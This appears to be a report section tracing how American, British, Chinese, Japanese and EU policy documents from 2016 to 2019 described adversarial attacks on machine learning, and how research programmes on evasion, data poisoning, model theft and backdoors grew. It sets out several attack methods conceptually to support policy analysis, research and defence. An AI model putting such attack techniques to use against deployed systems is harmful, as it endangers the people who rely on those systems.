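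The board's section on cyber security mostly covers hacking and spoofing (feeding a sensor a false signal). An enemy might tamper with parts before delivery, break in through a software update or imitate satellite-navigation signals. Safety features can also help an attacker. If a drone flies home whenever it detects a problem, an enemy can end its mission by causing a fault.

Only one short passage concerns an attack on learning itself. Some systems adjust their estimates of how likely or how damaging events are as they gain experience. The board wrote that an enemy who staged misleading events "might 'mis-train' the system". This is a poisoning attack on the battlefield. For example, an enemy could send empty trucks down a road every night until a surveillance system learned to ignore them, and then send trucks full of weapons.

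The board did not develop the idea further. It recommended secure supply chains, spare systems, counterintelligence against insiders and "reality checks" on what the sensors report, but no checks on the data a system learns from. In its section on testing, it suggested passing data from one copy of a program to another, because learning algorithms are "expert at finding that data which is useful". Nelson and colleagues had shown in 2008 that a spam filter could learn from harmful data just as readily. If machines shared data, an enemy who mis-trained one could mis-train the others. The board wanted to protect test data because it was concerned about theft.

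Neither this section nor the one on counter-autonomy describes adversarial examples, which differ from spoofing in where the error occurs. A spoofed navigation receiver gets a false signal, which a second instrument may expose. When a camera photographs an altered road sign, it records the sign correctly but the model misinterprets the image. The board's reality checks might still catch the error if another kind of sensor disagreed, but a better camera would not help.

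### Counter-autonomy

Counter-autonomy means defeating an opponent's autonomous machines. The board thought it urgent because such machines were already cheap and widespread. A small drone with autonomous flight control, a thermal sensor and capacity for a one-kilogram payload cost $400 on the Chinese shopping site Alibaba. China was also testing an underwater vehicle with a range of 1,000 kilometres. The board expected many potential enemies to place fewer restrictions than the United States on machines that kill.

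The board also wanted to avoid repeating a mistake from cyber warfare, where the United States had put most of its effort into attack and neglected its own defences. The Pentagon was now spending large sums on patches. The board wrote that people working on attack and defence should share what they learned. A red team would find a way to beat a machine, the machine's designers would respond, and the team would try again, with each round building on the last.

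The board suggested three ways to beat autonomous machines: deceiving those that follow rules, overloading the processors in a swarm, and disrupting the enemy's supplies. It proposed a permanent red team, copies of enemy machines to use as test targets, and autonomous opponents in military exercises. Since it wrote of deceiving "rules-based logic", it probably wasn't thinking of adversarial examples, but its argument applies to them too. It gave the Pentagon a reason to study such attacks that the White House documents didn't, because it suggested that American forces might want to use them. That creates a conflict of interest when a red team finds a weakness that both sides' machines share, since disclosing it helps American designers fix it but gives up a way to attack enemy machines.

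### JASON and the panda

JASON, a group of scientists who study technical questions for the US government, wrote *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (January 2017) after the Pentagon's research office asked it to explain recent progress in AI. The report includes an adversarial example. The subject may have reached JASON through Peter Norvig of Google, who briefed the group on machine learning on 27 June 2016. JASON credited him with two diagrams that accompany the example. Lynne Parker, a co-chair of the task force behind the White House research plan, briefed JASON the next day. The list of briefings gives only the title of her talk, which was about research funded by the National Science Foundation.

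JASON's main criticism was that deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, had advanced faster than its engineering. It used a scheme from a 1990 paper by the computer scientist Mary Shaw, in which a field begins as a craft, moves to commercial production by trial and error, and becomes true engineering only when it has a scientific basis. JASON placed deep learning early in the middle stage. It said researchers had neglected the "ilities", among them reliability, maintainability, verifiability and "attackability". It did not define "attackability", which presumably means how easily someone can attack a system.

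JASON used a famous adversarial example from the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues. A network identifies a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence, but after a change too faint to see, it identifies the photograph as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. JASON explained that the change follows the gradient, but it treated the result as a mistake by the machine and did not say that an enemy might cause it. It wrote that the military probably could not accept this type of mistake, though a company might.

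JASON attributed adversarial errors to "pockets" of wrong answers, which it thought inevitable in a space with millions of dimensions. It cited Goodfellow and colleagues, but they had argued that the errors fill broad regions. The difference matters for security because an attacker can reach a broad region whenever it is useful, whereas scattered pockets make the errors sound like rare accidents.

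JASON was clearer about verification, which means checking that a system does what its specification requires. The code that trains and runs a neural network is ordinary software, which engineers can check with effort. But the network's behaviour also depends on its weights, which vary with the training data and even with the order of the examples. Two networks trained differently for the same job will probably disagree about unusual inputs. JASON called a network's response to all possible inputs "unknowable". Engineers cannot test every input, because even a colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million values, and if each can take 256 levels, the number of possible images has more than seven million digits. When the Pentagon asked whether it could verify AI systems well enough to be sure of their security and control, JASON replied that the methods were "immature".

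It recommended that the Pentagon support research to turn AI into an engineering discipline, and that testers look for weaknesses outside the conditions a system was built for. It also suggested making the network one part of a larger system in which conventional software supervises it. This is also sound advice for defending against attackers, who would have to fool more than the network.

Another of JASON's suggestions could have made attacks easier. To save effort, JASON wrote, the Pentagon could take public image-recognition networks that others had already trained and retrain only the last few layers. The passage did not mention that anyone could study the public version to find image changes that fool the layers left unchanged, or that someone might have planted a backdoor before the Pentagon downloaded it.

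### From machine error to enemy attack

CNA (2017), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, used the panda picture in *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, also dated January 2017. Hoadley and Lucas (2018) reprinted it from there in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a report for the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress. They described the change to the photograph as "random distortion", which is a serious error because the change works only if someone calculates it.

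Hoadley and Lucas first used the panda as an example of AI's unpredictability, along with a program that wrongly described a picture as a boy holding a baseball bat because it did not understand the context. They later wrote that adversaries might cause such errors deliberately. In one experiment, researchers who knew the model and its training data put pieces of tape on a stop sign, and the model read it as a speed limit sign. In another, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a model label a picture of machine guns as a helicopter without access to the model or its data. The team chose the label arbitrarily and could as easily have made the model label a tank as an antelope.

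Hoadley and Lucas suggested making security a priority in storing training data and teaching operators to watch for these attacks. Training operators helps only if someone looks at the images, and the same report explained why often nobody would. The military's more than 11,000 drones recorded far more video than its staff could watch, and it wanted AI to watch the video instead.

They took two further warnings from a study that Greg Allen and Taniel Chan wrote for IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, in July 2017. The first was that a single flaw may affect a whole class of AI systems and could let an enemy defeat all of them at once, because copies of a program fail in the same way while human mistakes vary from person to person. The second was that stolen software works immediately, whereas a country that steals the plans of an F-35 fighter still needs years to find the materials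 and learn to build one. Allen and Chan were thinking of conventional theft, although Tramèr and colleagues had shown in 2016 that a customer could copy small models just by querying them. Allen and Chan also urged the government to invest heavily in "counter-AI" for both attack and defence, an idea close to the board's counter-autonomy.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 others published in February 2018, is mainly about people who use AI to do harm, for instance by automating hacking or forging video. It also lists unsolved weaknesses in AI itself: data poisoning, adversarial examples and flaws in the design of a system's goals. Parker showed the same three items on a slide in 2018, so she may have taken them from this report. The report also recommends that policymakers work closely with technical researchers to prevent misuse.

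The most complete account of attacks on AI in this group came from a critic of military AI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a non-profit that campaigns for civil liberties online. EFF published a white paper for military planners in August 2018 (EFF, 2018), two months after Google, under pressure from its employees, said it would stop working on the Pentagon's drone-video project when its contract ended. EFF explained that markings on an object can make a harmless thing look like a threat, or a threat look harmless. It called white-box attacks very easy and black-box attacks fairly efficient. It also covered data poisoning and "model stealing", its name for model extraction. EFF wrote that defences had made adversarial attacks harder but that nobody had solved the problem.

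The table compares the six documents.

| Document | Attacks on AI | Imagined attacker | Main requests to government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Science Board, June 2016 | Spoofing, hacking and, briefly, "mis-training" | An enemy force in wartime | Adopt autonomy faster, use red teams at every stage, develop counter-autonomy |
| JASON, January 2017 | Adversarial images, described as errors | None described | Fund research on AI engineering |
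| Allen and Chan, July 2017 | A flaw shared by many systems, theft of software | Foreign powers such as China | Invest in "counter-AI" |
| *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, February 2018 | Poisoning and adversarial examples, though most of the report is about attacks using AI | Criminals, terrorists and states | Work with researchers to prevent misuse |
| Hoadley and Lucas, April 2018 | Altered objects and images, hacking, theft of software | Rival countries and other adversaries | Consider training operators and protecting training data |
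| EFF, August 2018 | Adversarial examples, poisoning, model stealing, hacking | Enemy states and some armed groups | Keep machine learning away from enemy input, share safety research, negotiate limits |

Descriptions of adversarial attacks became more precise over these two years, and the last two, by Hoadley and Lucas and by EFF, were the most precise. EFF also asked for the most restraint, though its knowledge of the attacks may not be the only reason, since it also cited humanitarian concerns.

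### Faster adoption or more caution

The Defense Science Board wanted the Pentagon to "take immediate action" to speed up its use of autonomy. Missile defence and cyber warfare can require decisions faster than people can make them. Autonomous machines can keep working when an enemy jams their communications, and they can keep soldiers out of danger. Rivals could buy much of the same technology, so the board thought the United States would lose its lead if it waited. It saw security as a condition for faster adoption, because commanders would not use machines they did not trust.

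The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that, until researchers could prevent adversarial attacks, militaries should not use machine learning where an enemy could influence the input, either directly or in a foreseeable indirect way. This would rule out using it to choose targets, control weapons or do most command and intelligence work. An enemy who took control of one drone might also be able to take control of every drone with the same software.

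EFF's other main fear was that two countries' automated weapons could react to each other and start a war by accident, with no attacker involved. EFF compared this to the American stock market crash of 2010, in which one trader's actions interacted with automated trading programs. Although markets can usually recover from such a failure, a war might not stop.

EFF did not apply its rule consistently. It named defensive cybersecurity as a suitable use of machine learning, but by its own rule this is one of the riskier uses. A program that looks for intruders has to examine data that the intruders send, and Biggio and colleagues had shown in 2013 how to get malicious files past such a detector.

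The practical disagreement is about whether testing can find enough weaknesses before an enemy does. The evidence available by 2018 favoured EFF. Carlini and Wagner had broken a defence that withstood earlier attacks, and their warning also applies to red teams, since another attacker may fool a system that a red team could not. The board itself expected some weaknesses to remain hidden until after deployment. Red teams are still worthwhile because they find fixable flaws, but a passed test is weak grounds for trusting a system with weapons.

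That doesn't answer the board's argument about rivals, because a country that gives up a useful weapon may fall behind one that accepts the risk. EFF proposed talks between armed forces, agreements on limits and open research on making AI more robust, which would help rivals avoid accidents too. It also wanted the government's policy on disclosing software flaws to give more weight to defence. EFF argued that every country gains from talks about accidental war. This is plausible, but holding back a weapon is harder, because it puts a country at a disadvantage if others don't follow. EFF conceded that the temptation to race might be inevitable.

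Hoadley and Lucas reported both arguments without choosing between them. Some analysts expected an advantage for any military that used AI widely, even if the AI's decisions were only acceptable. Others worried about "technical debt", the problems that developers leave to deal with later. Each new system might add little danger by itself, but together they could make a catastrophe more likely, especially in an arms race.

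The board and EFF did agree about logistics. The board chose supply planning as the first test for software that learns because experts can quickly judge whether a delivery plan is good. EFF recommended logistics because mistakes there are less likely to be catastrophic. A false order for spare parts can still harm an army, but someone may notice it before anyone fires a weapon.

Unclassified Pentagon investment in AI grew from just over $600 million in fiscal year 2016 to $927 million in fiscal year 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), an updated edition of Hoadley and Lucas's report. Those totals do not show how much of the money went to weapons, logistics or protecting AI from attack.

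## How other governments' strategies described the threat, 2016 to 2018

In the same week of October 2016 that the White House released its two documents, a committee of Britain's House of Commons published a report on AI that did not describe adversarial attacks. In April 2018 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber, spent several pages on them and asked the government to act. Other governments were also writing AI plans in these years, but the British case is especially useful for explaining why some advisers named the threat and others didn't, because parliamentary committees publish the evidence they receive. Readers can often see which witness supplied a point, whereas it is not known who wrote the White House paragraph.

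Select committees are groups of members who investigate a subject and make recommendations. The government replies and may decline to follow the recommendations, so a committee's report is advice and not a national strategy.

### The House of Commons, October 2016

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee began its inquiry in March 2016, after the government had been unable to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), the committee's report, drew on 67 written submissions, 12 witnesses and a visit to Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London. The committee agreed the text on 13 September, a month before the American research plan appeared, so it cannot have copied from that plan. It did mention the White House workshops as a sign that other countries were looking at the same issues.

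The committee came closest to discussing adversarial attacks in a section on safety and control. It wrote that AI systems should work as intended, without unwanted behaviour arising "either by accident or maliciously". The rest of the section is about systems that go wrong without being attacked. Several witnesses said that engineers had no good way to check a system that keeps learning after its release. Attackers can also poison such a system, as Twitter users had done with Microsoft's chatbot Tay in the month the inquiry began. The committee did not mention Tay, although one of its witnesses worked for Microsoft.

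Stephen Muggleton, who represented an association of AI researchers, wanted a testing method that would find exactly where a system had failed, so that its developers could retrain it. This is good advice for accidents, but early tests of adversarial training had shown that retraining gives only partial protection against an attacker.

The committee listed spam filtering among the everyday uses of machine learning but did not mention that spammers had spent more than a decade learning to get past such filters. That example would have been a simple way to explain adversarial attacks to a member of parliament.

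Witnesses also asked for more openness. Dave Coplin of Microsoft said people must be able to inspect the rules behind an algorithm's decisions, and the roboticist Alan Winfield wanted investigators to be able to examine the logic behind a disastrous decision. As in the White House's companion report, nobody discussed what an attacker might learn from the same information.

The committee listed six key ethical issues, including verification, privacy and safety, but security was not among them. It recommended a leadership council for robotics and a standing commission on AI at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science. The committee did not ask either body to address adversarial attacks, though both could have done so.

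### The government's chief scientist, November 2016

The Government Office for Science published *Artificial intelligence* on 9 November 2016, four weeks after the American plan. It is also advice, though from inside the government. The office wrote that the views were those of the chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, and that none of several ideas for regulating AI was "currently suggested as government policy".

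Matt Hancock, the minister for digital policy, wrote in a foreword that AI raised questions about "strong cyber defences", but the paper doesn't answer them. Its main passage on cybersecurity describes companies that use AI to detect unusual behaviour on a network and doesn't mention that an intruder might fool the AI.

The office came closer to describing the threat when it warned that if an organisation explains exactly how its algorithm makes decisions, people and companies may change their behaviour, "gaming the system". For example, if a lender revealed that its software penalises frequent changes of address, an applicant might leave some addresses out. This resembles a good-word attack on a spam filter. The office therefore recognised a drawback of openness that the Commons committee had overlooked. However, it presented the problem as a consequence of publishing the details, even though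 an attacker can learn much the same by querying the model.

The office's discussion of data has the same gap. It described a university that trains software on past admissions decisions, which then learns the prejudices of earlier admissions staff. The office considered only bad data that enters a system by accident, not data that an attacker puts there on purpose. On privacy, it warned that AI can infer personal details from public information, such as a person's online behaviour. It did not mention that a model may reveal facts about the records it was trained on, which Fredrikson and colleagues had shown by 2015.

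The omission matters because the office suggested that government use AI to reduce fraud. People who commit fraud have money at stake and can try again when a claim fails, much like spammers.

The paper doesn't mention adversarial attacks, although the office consulted Microsoft's machine intelligence researchers and members of Cambridge University's Computing Laboratory, some of whom had probably heard of adversarial examples. It grew out of a February 2016 seminar on legal and ethical issues and was deliberately light on technical detail. The experts were there to discuss consent, bias and responsibility for mistakes.

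### What witnesses told the House of Lords

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *AI in the UK* (2018) describes adversarial attacks in its section on crime. The Lords had set up the committee on 29 June 2017 to consider the "economic, ethical and social implications" of AI, a brief close to that of the Commons committee. UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018), which announced the report, also put ethics first.

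The committee described "adversarial AI" as a growing field in which researchers who understand how AI systems work try to fool them. It said that changes too small for a person to notice in pictures, three-dimensional models or signs could make a system identify them as completely different objects. Many altered digital images do look unchanged to people, but the claim is overstated for road signs, since the best-known attack on them used pieces of tape that anyone could see.

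The warning about altered pictures and signs came from Julian Estevez's written evidence. The Reverend Lyndon Drake warned that someone could hold up a printed picture that makes a self-driving car crash, or send internet traffic that makes an automated weapon detect a threat and kill an innocent person. He conceded that people can also fool conventional software and human beings, but argued that engineers can afterwards trace and correct the reasoning of conventional software, which is often impossible with machine learning.

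NCC Group, a cybersecurity company, thought it inevitable that criminals would use machine learning once it was profitable. It also said that the "black box nature" of most machine-learning products gave attackers many ways to manipulate the data. "Black box" here means that people cannot easily understand how the product works, not that an attacker sees only its outputs. Opacity may make an attack harder to notice, but it does not cause the weakness, since spammers had also beaten filters that were easy to understand.

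The committee also questioned Chris Hankin, who co-directed Imperial College London's Institute for Security Science and Technology. Imperial's edited summary of his evidence, *What does artificial intelligence mean for cyber security?* (2018), includes a question that uses the term "adversarial AI". The committee therefore seems to have had the subject in mind before he spoke, presumably because of the written submissions.

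Hankin reported that researchers at his institution were experimenting with training an attacker to get past the classifiers that look for intruders on a network. He said that an attacker who can "get into the right part of the system" can learn much about the classifier and add noise to the attack so that the classifier misses it. A listener could easily have concluded that the attacker must break in first, which black-box attacks do not require.

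Hankin concluded that AI should not be the only defence, and JASON had given the Pentagon similar advice. Hankin's example was Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, in one version by making them spin too fast. A detector that watched network traffic might have caught Stuxnet, or the attackers might have fooled the detector, but anyone standing near the centrifuges would have noticed something was wrong.

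Hankin also thought that, for the moment, the usual advice about updates and passwords still applied to attacks that used AI. The attacks in the news in 2017, such as the WannaCry ransomware, had succeeded because people had not installed the latest software patches.

### How serious the Lords thought it was

The committee wrote that it was "not yet clear" how serious the problem would be outside the laboratory. Most adversarial images worked only from a particular angle and usually failed after a slight rotation or zoom, though recent experiments had produced attacks that survived such changes. This was a fair summary of the evidence, which was as mixed as the 2016 results with printed photographs and eyeglass frames.

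The committee's main reason for doubt, the effect of angles and zoom, applies to cars and cameras but not to the cybersecurity products that worried NCC Group and Hankin. An attacker sends those products a malicious file or network traffic in digital form, so it arrives unchanged. Cybersecurity was also one of the uses that most concerned the committee.

Poisoning came up separately as "data sabotage", a phrase from the company 10x Future Technology. The company expected criminals to destroy or alter training data, or to inject "large quantities of misleading data". Nelson and colleagues had shown with a spam filter that small quantities could be enough. NCC Group added that investigators might struggle to prosecute anyone, because the source of a few corrupted records could be very hard to find.

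NCC Group offered three remedies:

- Developers could try to detect dangerous inputs and reject them before they reach the model. Detectors of this kind had fared badly against Carlini and Wagner's attack.
- Organisations could check and clean their data, especially if it came from the internet or from users. NCC Group thought this more important.
- The government could consider making independent checks of AI systems compulsory, particularly for those that guard computer networks.

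The same section also covers criminal uses of AI, such as automating fraudulent emails, and these affected the debate about publishing research. Researchers at Cambridge told the committee that about 1% of AI research on applications with a high risk of misuse should stay unpublished. Hankin preferred guidelines to firm rules. He pointed to "bug bounties", which software companies pay to people who report flaws, so that the companies can fix them before others find out. That precedent suits conventional software better than machine learning, because a company that hears about an adversarial example may have no fix to release, and secrecy would leave its customers unaware of a weakness that an attacker could find independently.

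### The recommendation and the government's reply

The Lords committee was surprised that the Cabinet Office's interim cybersecurity science strategy of December 2017 mentioned the opportunities of AI for cybersecurity but not the risks. The American cybersecurity plan had mentioned the manipulation of machine learning nearly two years earlier. The committee thought the omission especially important because the government was under pressure to release more of its data for public use, and it worried that someone might corrupt the data before others relied on it. The White House task force had also urged agencies to share data, but it did not connect sharing with the risk of corruption.

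The committee recommended that the final version of the strategy cover the risks as well as the opportunities. It also asked for research on protecting public and private datasets from sabotage, and for guidance based on the results. The report's opening summary repeats the recommendation, whereas the summary of the American research plan left out deliberate attacks.

The committee's recommendation was narrower than the evidence. Most of the technical description was about altered images and signs, but the only research the committee specifically asked for was on poisoned data. The recommendation also left out NCC Group's suggestion of compulsory independent checks and Hankin's request for more funded student places combining cybersecurity with AI.

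In June 2018 the UK Government welcomed the recommendation. It said that the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport would "consider this" while developing the strategy, because AI could transform both the threats to cybersecurity and the solutions. It did not mention data sabotage or promise any research on it. Unlike the three British reports, this reply gives the government's own position.

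Elsewhere in the same reply, ministers described a competition for companies to build tools that identify online still images from Daesh, also known as Islamic State. The group's supporters would have an obvious reason from the start to alter their images until the software missed them, but the paragraph about the competition does not mention this. The government also listed £250 million for connected and autonomous vehicles, the technology in Drake's first example.

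### Plans outside Britain

China's AI planning began before the American research plan of October 2016, so national AI planning did not simply spread from Washington. In May 2016 the Chinese government published the "Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan, translated by CSET, to support new businesses and economic growth. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued a much broader plan on 20 July 2017, and DigiChina published an English version, *Full Translation* (2017), within two weeks. The industry ministry then set nearer-term goals, up to 2020, in a document that Triolo and Kania (2018), in *Translation*, describe as filling in parts of the State Council's plan, with some measurable targets. All three documents are government plans rather than advice.

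In July 2017, a conference convened by Japan's communications ministry produced draft guidelines for AI developers, intended for international discussion. Security was one of their nine principles. The conference asked developers to consider whether unauthorised outsiders could steer a system, and whether it could withstand physical attacks and accidents. This is mostly the language of general cybersecurity, although the conference recognised that a system's behaviour may change as it learns.

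The European Commission's coordinated plan of December 2018 distinguished three subjects that other documents often mixed: using AI for security, protecting AI from attack, and dealing with people who use AI to do harm. The Commission's independent expert group was more specific in its voluntary ethics guidelines of April 2019, which made technical robustness and safety one of seven requirements for trustworthy AI and named data poisoning and "model leakage" among the possible attacks. Leakage threatens confidentiality, which the American paragraph of 2016 had left out.

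The table compares the documents whose treatment of attacks is clearest.

| Document | Date | Status | Attack named | Kind of language | Action proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons Science and Technology Committee | October 2016 | Advice | None, apart from the word "maliciously" | None | None on attacks |
| Government Office for Science | November 2016 | Advice from inside government | None, apart from "gaming the system" | General cybersecurity | None on attacks |
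| Japan's draft guidelines | July 2017 | Draft for international discussion | Control by outsiders, physical attack | General cybersecurity | Developers should consider security |
| House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence | April 2018 | Advice | Evasion and poisoning | Technical | Research and guidance on protecting data |
| UK Government reply | June 2018 | Government position | None | General cybersecurity | Consider the risks in a later strategy |
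| EU expert guidelines | April 2019 | Advice | Poisoning and model leakage | Technical | Developers should protect systems from attack |

### Why some named it and others did not

A document's purpose affected how it treated adversarial attacks. The American research plan listed problems for scientists to work on, so an unsolved kind of attack belonged in it. The White House's companion report, published by the same council in the same month, covered policy in general and did not name adversarial machine learning in its recommendations. Since the two documents shared a date and an institution, purpose is a good explanation for that difference. The British reports of 2016, like the companion report, were mainly about jobs, ethics and law.

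The witnesses explain the difference between the two British committees better than purpose does, because the committees' subjects were so similar. Job titles suggest that none of the twelve people who spoke to the Commons committee worked in computer security. They came from robotics, machine learning, education, business consulting, research funding and a campaign to limit autonomous weapons. The Lords committee heard from Hankin, from NCC Group and from Mark Briers, who ran the Alan Turing Institute's defence and security programme. It also received written evidence on fooled or corrupted systems from people outside computer security.

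Although the Government Office for Science spoke to people who built machine-learning systems, it asked them mainly about law and ethics. The Lords asked directly about adversarial AI and protecting data, and got answers they could quote.

Military involvement seems to have mattered less in Britain than it may have in the United States, where security officials held a large share of the task force's seats. The Commons committee discussed autonomous weapons without considering that an enemy might fool them. The Lords heard from an arms manufacturer and a serving officer, but their recommendations on weapons concern only how the government should define "autonomous". Drake's warning about a deceived weapon appears in the section on crime and had no effect on those recommendations. Walport and the head official of the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing and counter-terrorism,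 had jointly chaired the seminar behind his paper. In the British reports, the detailed warnings came from a private security company, a university and individual members of the public.

The effect of the date is harder to separate from the effect of the choice of witnesses, because the Lords reported eighteen months after the Commons. In that time researchers had fooled image recognition with three-dimensional objects and altered road signs, and the Lords mentioned both. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had also appeared in February 2018, and the Lords cited its warning about fraudulent emails. More publicity would have made it more likely that someone would write to the Lords committee about attacks. The Commons committee could still have named them in 2016, since the American task force did so in the same week that the committee reported. If the committee had asked a security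 researcher that summer, it could have heard about poisoned spam filters, printed photographs and copied models.

There are too few documents to isolate a single cause. The most likely explanation is that each document's purpose shaped which questions officials asked and whom they invited, and that a growing body of research made a warning about adversarial attacks more likely each year.

### Copied or separate

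The Lords committee probably did not take its account from the American plan. It wrote of "adversarial AI" and "data sabotage", where the American plan has "adversarial machine learning" and "contaminating" data. It also did not mention prosthetics or modified algorithms, the two oddest items in the American list, and would probably have kept one of them if it had copied the paragraph. Both texts describe subtle changes to objects, but almost anyone summarising the research would use similar words. The committee's footnotes for these passages cite evidence given to its own inquiry.

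The footnotes can't show what witnesses had read before they wrote to the committee. NCC Group used the term "adversarial machine learning", which is in the American plan but had also been the standard name of the research field for years, so the company could have learned it from the plan or from the field.

Both warnings drew on the same research, so they were not fully independent. Scientists in many countries read that research online soon after it appeared, so an official in Washington and a witness in London could learn of the same experiment without reading each other's documents. Estevez, Drake and 10x Future Technology raised different parts of the subject in separate submissions, which is easier to explain by widely available research than by a single paragraph on page 29 of an American plan.

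## From a research priority to programmes, standards and law, 2018 to 2026

The research plan of October 2016 gave no agency the task of studying adversarial attacks. DARPA and IARPA, which fund research for the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, took up the subject in 2018 and 2019. Both had supplied members of the task force that produced the plan. Standards and laws followed more slowly. The European Union's AI Act requires some AI systems to be protected against such attacks, but the requirement will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

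### Research programmes at DARPA and IARPA

In September 2018 DARPA announced AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion over several years. Its aims included making AI systems harder to deceive, automating security clearances, reducing the data and electricity that machine learning needs, and giving machines common sense. The money covered new and existing programmes, so the total doesn't show how much DARPA spent on adversarial attacks.

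DARPA announced its programme on adversarial attacks, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), in *Defending against adversarial artificial intelligence* (2019). Its manager, Hava Siegelmann, said that engineers had "rushed ahead, paying little attention to vulnerabilities". Much as Carlini and Wagner had in 2016, DARPA said that existing defences were designed to stop particular attacks and failed against others. GARD's researchers would instead start from a scenario and look for defences against the many attacks possible in it. Siegelmann compared this to the immune system, which remembers an infection and responds better the next time.

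DARPA divided the work into three parts: a theory of what makes a model defensible, defences based on that theory, and a testbed to measure how well they worked. Researchers would begin with images and move on to video, audio and systems that combine several sensors. The announcement gave no budget. Siegelmann wanted machine learning to be "incapable of being deceived", but no defence had come close to that by 2019.

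GARD's best-known products are tools for testing. The testbed, Armory, runs attacks and defences under the same conditions so that researchers can compare the results. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which IBM started before GARD, is a software library of attacks and defences. A dataset called APRICOT contains more than 1,000 photographs, taken in public places, of printed patches designed to fool object-detection programs. These tools make it easier to try many attacks on a new defence, but researchers still need to design an attack for that particular defence, as Carlini and Wagner did to break defensive distillation.

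IARPA announced two programmes in December 2018. One of them, Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI), concerned backdoors, which are hard to find because an inspector usually has neither the trigger nor the data used to plant the backdoor. NIST, the US standards agency, therefore ran a contest in which it trained large collections of models, put backdoors in about half of them, and asked research teams to write programs that could detect whether a model had one.

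For each model, a team's program gives a probability p that the model has a backdoor. NIST scored the answers with a standard formula:

loss = −[y · ln(p) + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 if the model has a backdoor and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower loss is better. A program that always outputs 0.5 gets a loss of 0.69. An output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 when the model has a backdoor and 2.30 when it is clean. The formula penalises confident mistakes heavily, which suits a customer who must decide whether to use a model someone else has trained.

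One way to look for a backdoor is to search for the smallest change that makes a model put many different images in the same category. In a clean model that change is usually large. If a few pixels in one corner are enough, they may be the trigger, or something close to it. The search is much harder when the trigger is a phrase or a change to the whole image, so NIST made later rounds more varied, moving from artificial road signs to language and other tasks.

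IARPA's other programme, Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems (SAILS), studied how to stop models from revealing their training data. It covered model inversion and membership inference, attacks that the 2016 paragraph had omitted.

### What researchers told the government in 2019

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published the proceedings of two relevant workshops in 2019. *Robust Machine Learning Algorithms and Systems* (Casola and Ali, 2019) describes one of them, which the intelligence agencies paid for. The workshop's planning committee had the task of "ensuring the quality of machine-generated analytic products", so the agencies presumably wanted to know whether analysts could rely on machine output. One talk covered ways to get past defences against adversarial examples. Jason Matheny, who had co-chaired the 2016 task force, sat on the board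 responsible for intelligence studies.

At the other workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019), Yevgeniy Vorobeychik of Washington University described strengthening the kind of malicious-PDF detectors that Biggio and colleagues had attacked in 2013. The method was a form of adversarial training, using malicious files that get past the detector. Producing such files is slow, because each altered file must still open and do harm. Researchers usually save time by altering the list of numbers that describes a file, without checking whether any real file could have those numbers. Vorobeychik's group tested whether a detector trained with this shortcut could withstand attacks that used real files. One of these attacks, EvadeML, adds, removes and replaces parts of a PDF by a process modelled on evolution, and keeps the versions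 that work.

The shortcut worked well for detectors that examine a file's content, but much less well for those that examine its internal structure. The group got better results when it identified features an attacker could not change without making the file harmless, and accounted for them in training. A good score against simulated attackers was therefore weak evidence of how a detector would perform against real ones, even in a field with many years of experience.

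At the same workshop, David Martinez of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory said that an attacker can target the data before it reaches the model, the hardware or the people who use the results, and that no useful measure existed of how robust a whole system was. Wenke Lee of the Georgia Institute of Technology was more optimistic about defending against some attacks on images. He said that ordinary image compression can remove the fine changes that cause a model's errors while leaving the picture looking the same. But this helps only if the attacker hasn't planned for it, because attacks can be designed to survive compression, just as they can be designed to survive printing.

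Federal officials held a third workshop at the University of Maryland from 4 to 6 June 2019 to help plan future research. Vanderbilt University's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Workshop* (2020) lists the participants, who included Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel and Mahmood Sharif, whose attacks had helped to establish the subject, and staff from DARPA, IARPA, NIST and the National Security Agency. Michael Garris, who had co-chaired the White House's AI subcommittee in 2016, also attended. The record contains no comparable meeting between officials in 2016 and the people who had carried out the attacks.

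The participants concluded that nobody yet had a satisfactory definition of a secure AI system. They asked for ways to specify what an AI system should do and to prove that it does so, for each component and for the whole system. For example, an error in a camera's model can cause a sound decision-making program to do the wrong thing. They declined to write a list of tasks for agencies, which they thought would take many organisations many years.

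### How the American wording changed

The National Science and Technology Council updated its research plan later the same month. It reprinted the 2016 paragraph almost unchanged, including the mention of modified algorithms and the unexplained reference to prosthetics, and added more than a page of new text earlier in the same chapter. There the council wrote that AI systems can "do the wrong thing, learn the wrong thing, or reveal the wrong thing", and matched these failures to adversarial examples, data poisoning and model inversion, respectively. It listed GARD, TrojAI and SAILS beside the text, three programmes that correspond fairly closely to these failures.

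This was a large improvement. The council covered leaks of training data, replaced "contaminating" with the field's own terms, and admitted that technical solutions "remain elusive". It also asked for defences with provable guarantees against defined classes of attacker, which amounts to asking researchers for a threat model. But it called adversarial machine learning an "emerging" field fifteen years after Dalvi and colleagues had described the contest between spammers and filters.

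The update was still a research plan. The council wrote that the plan did not recommend policy or regulation, or define research agendas for agencies. The council had asked for public comments in September 2018 and received nearly 50. In its summary of them, the council stressed fairness, transparency, datasets and partnerships with companies, and did not mention attacks. The new text therefore more likely came from the new programmes and the growth of research than from public pressure.

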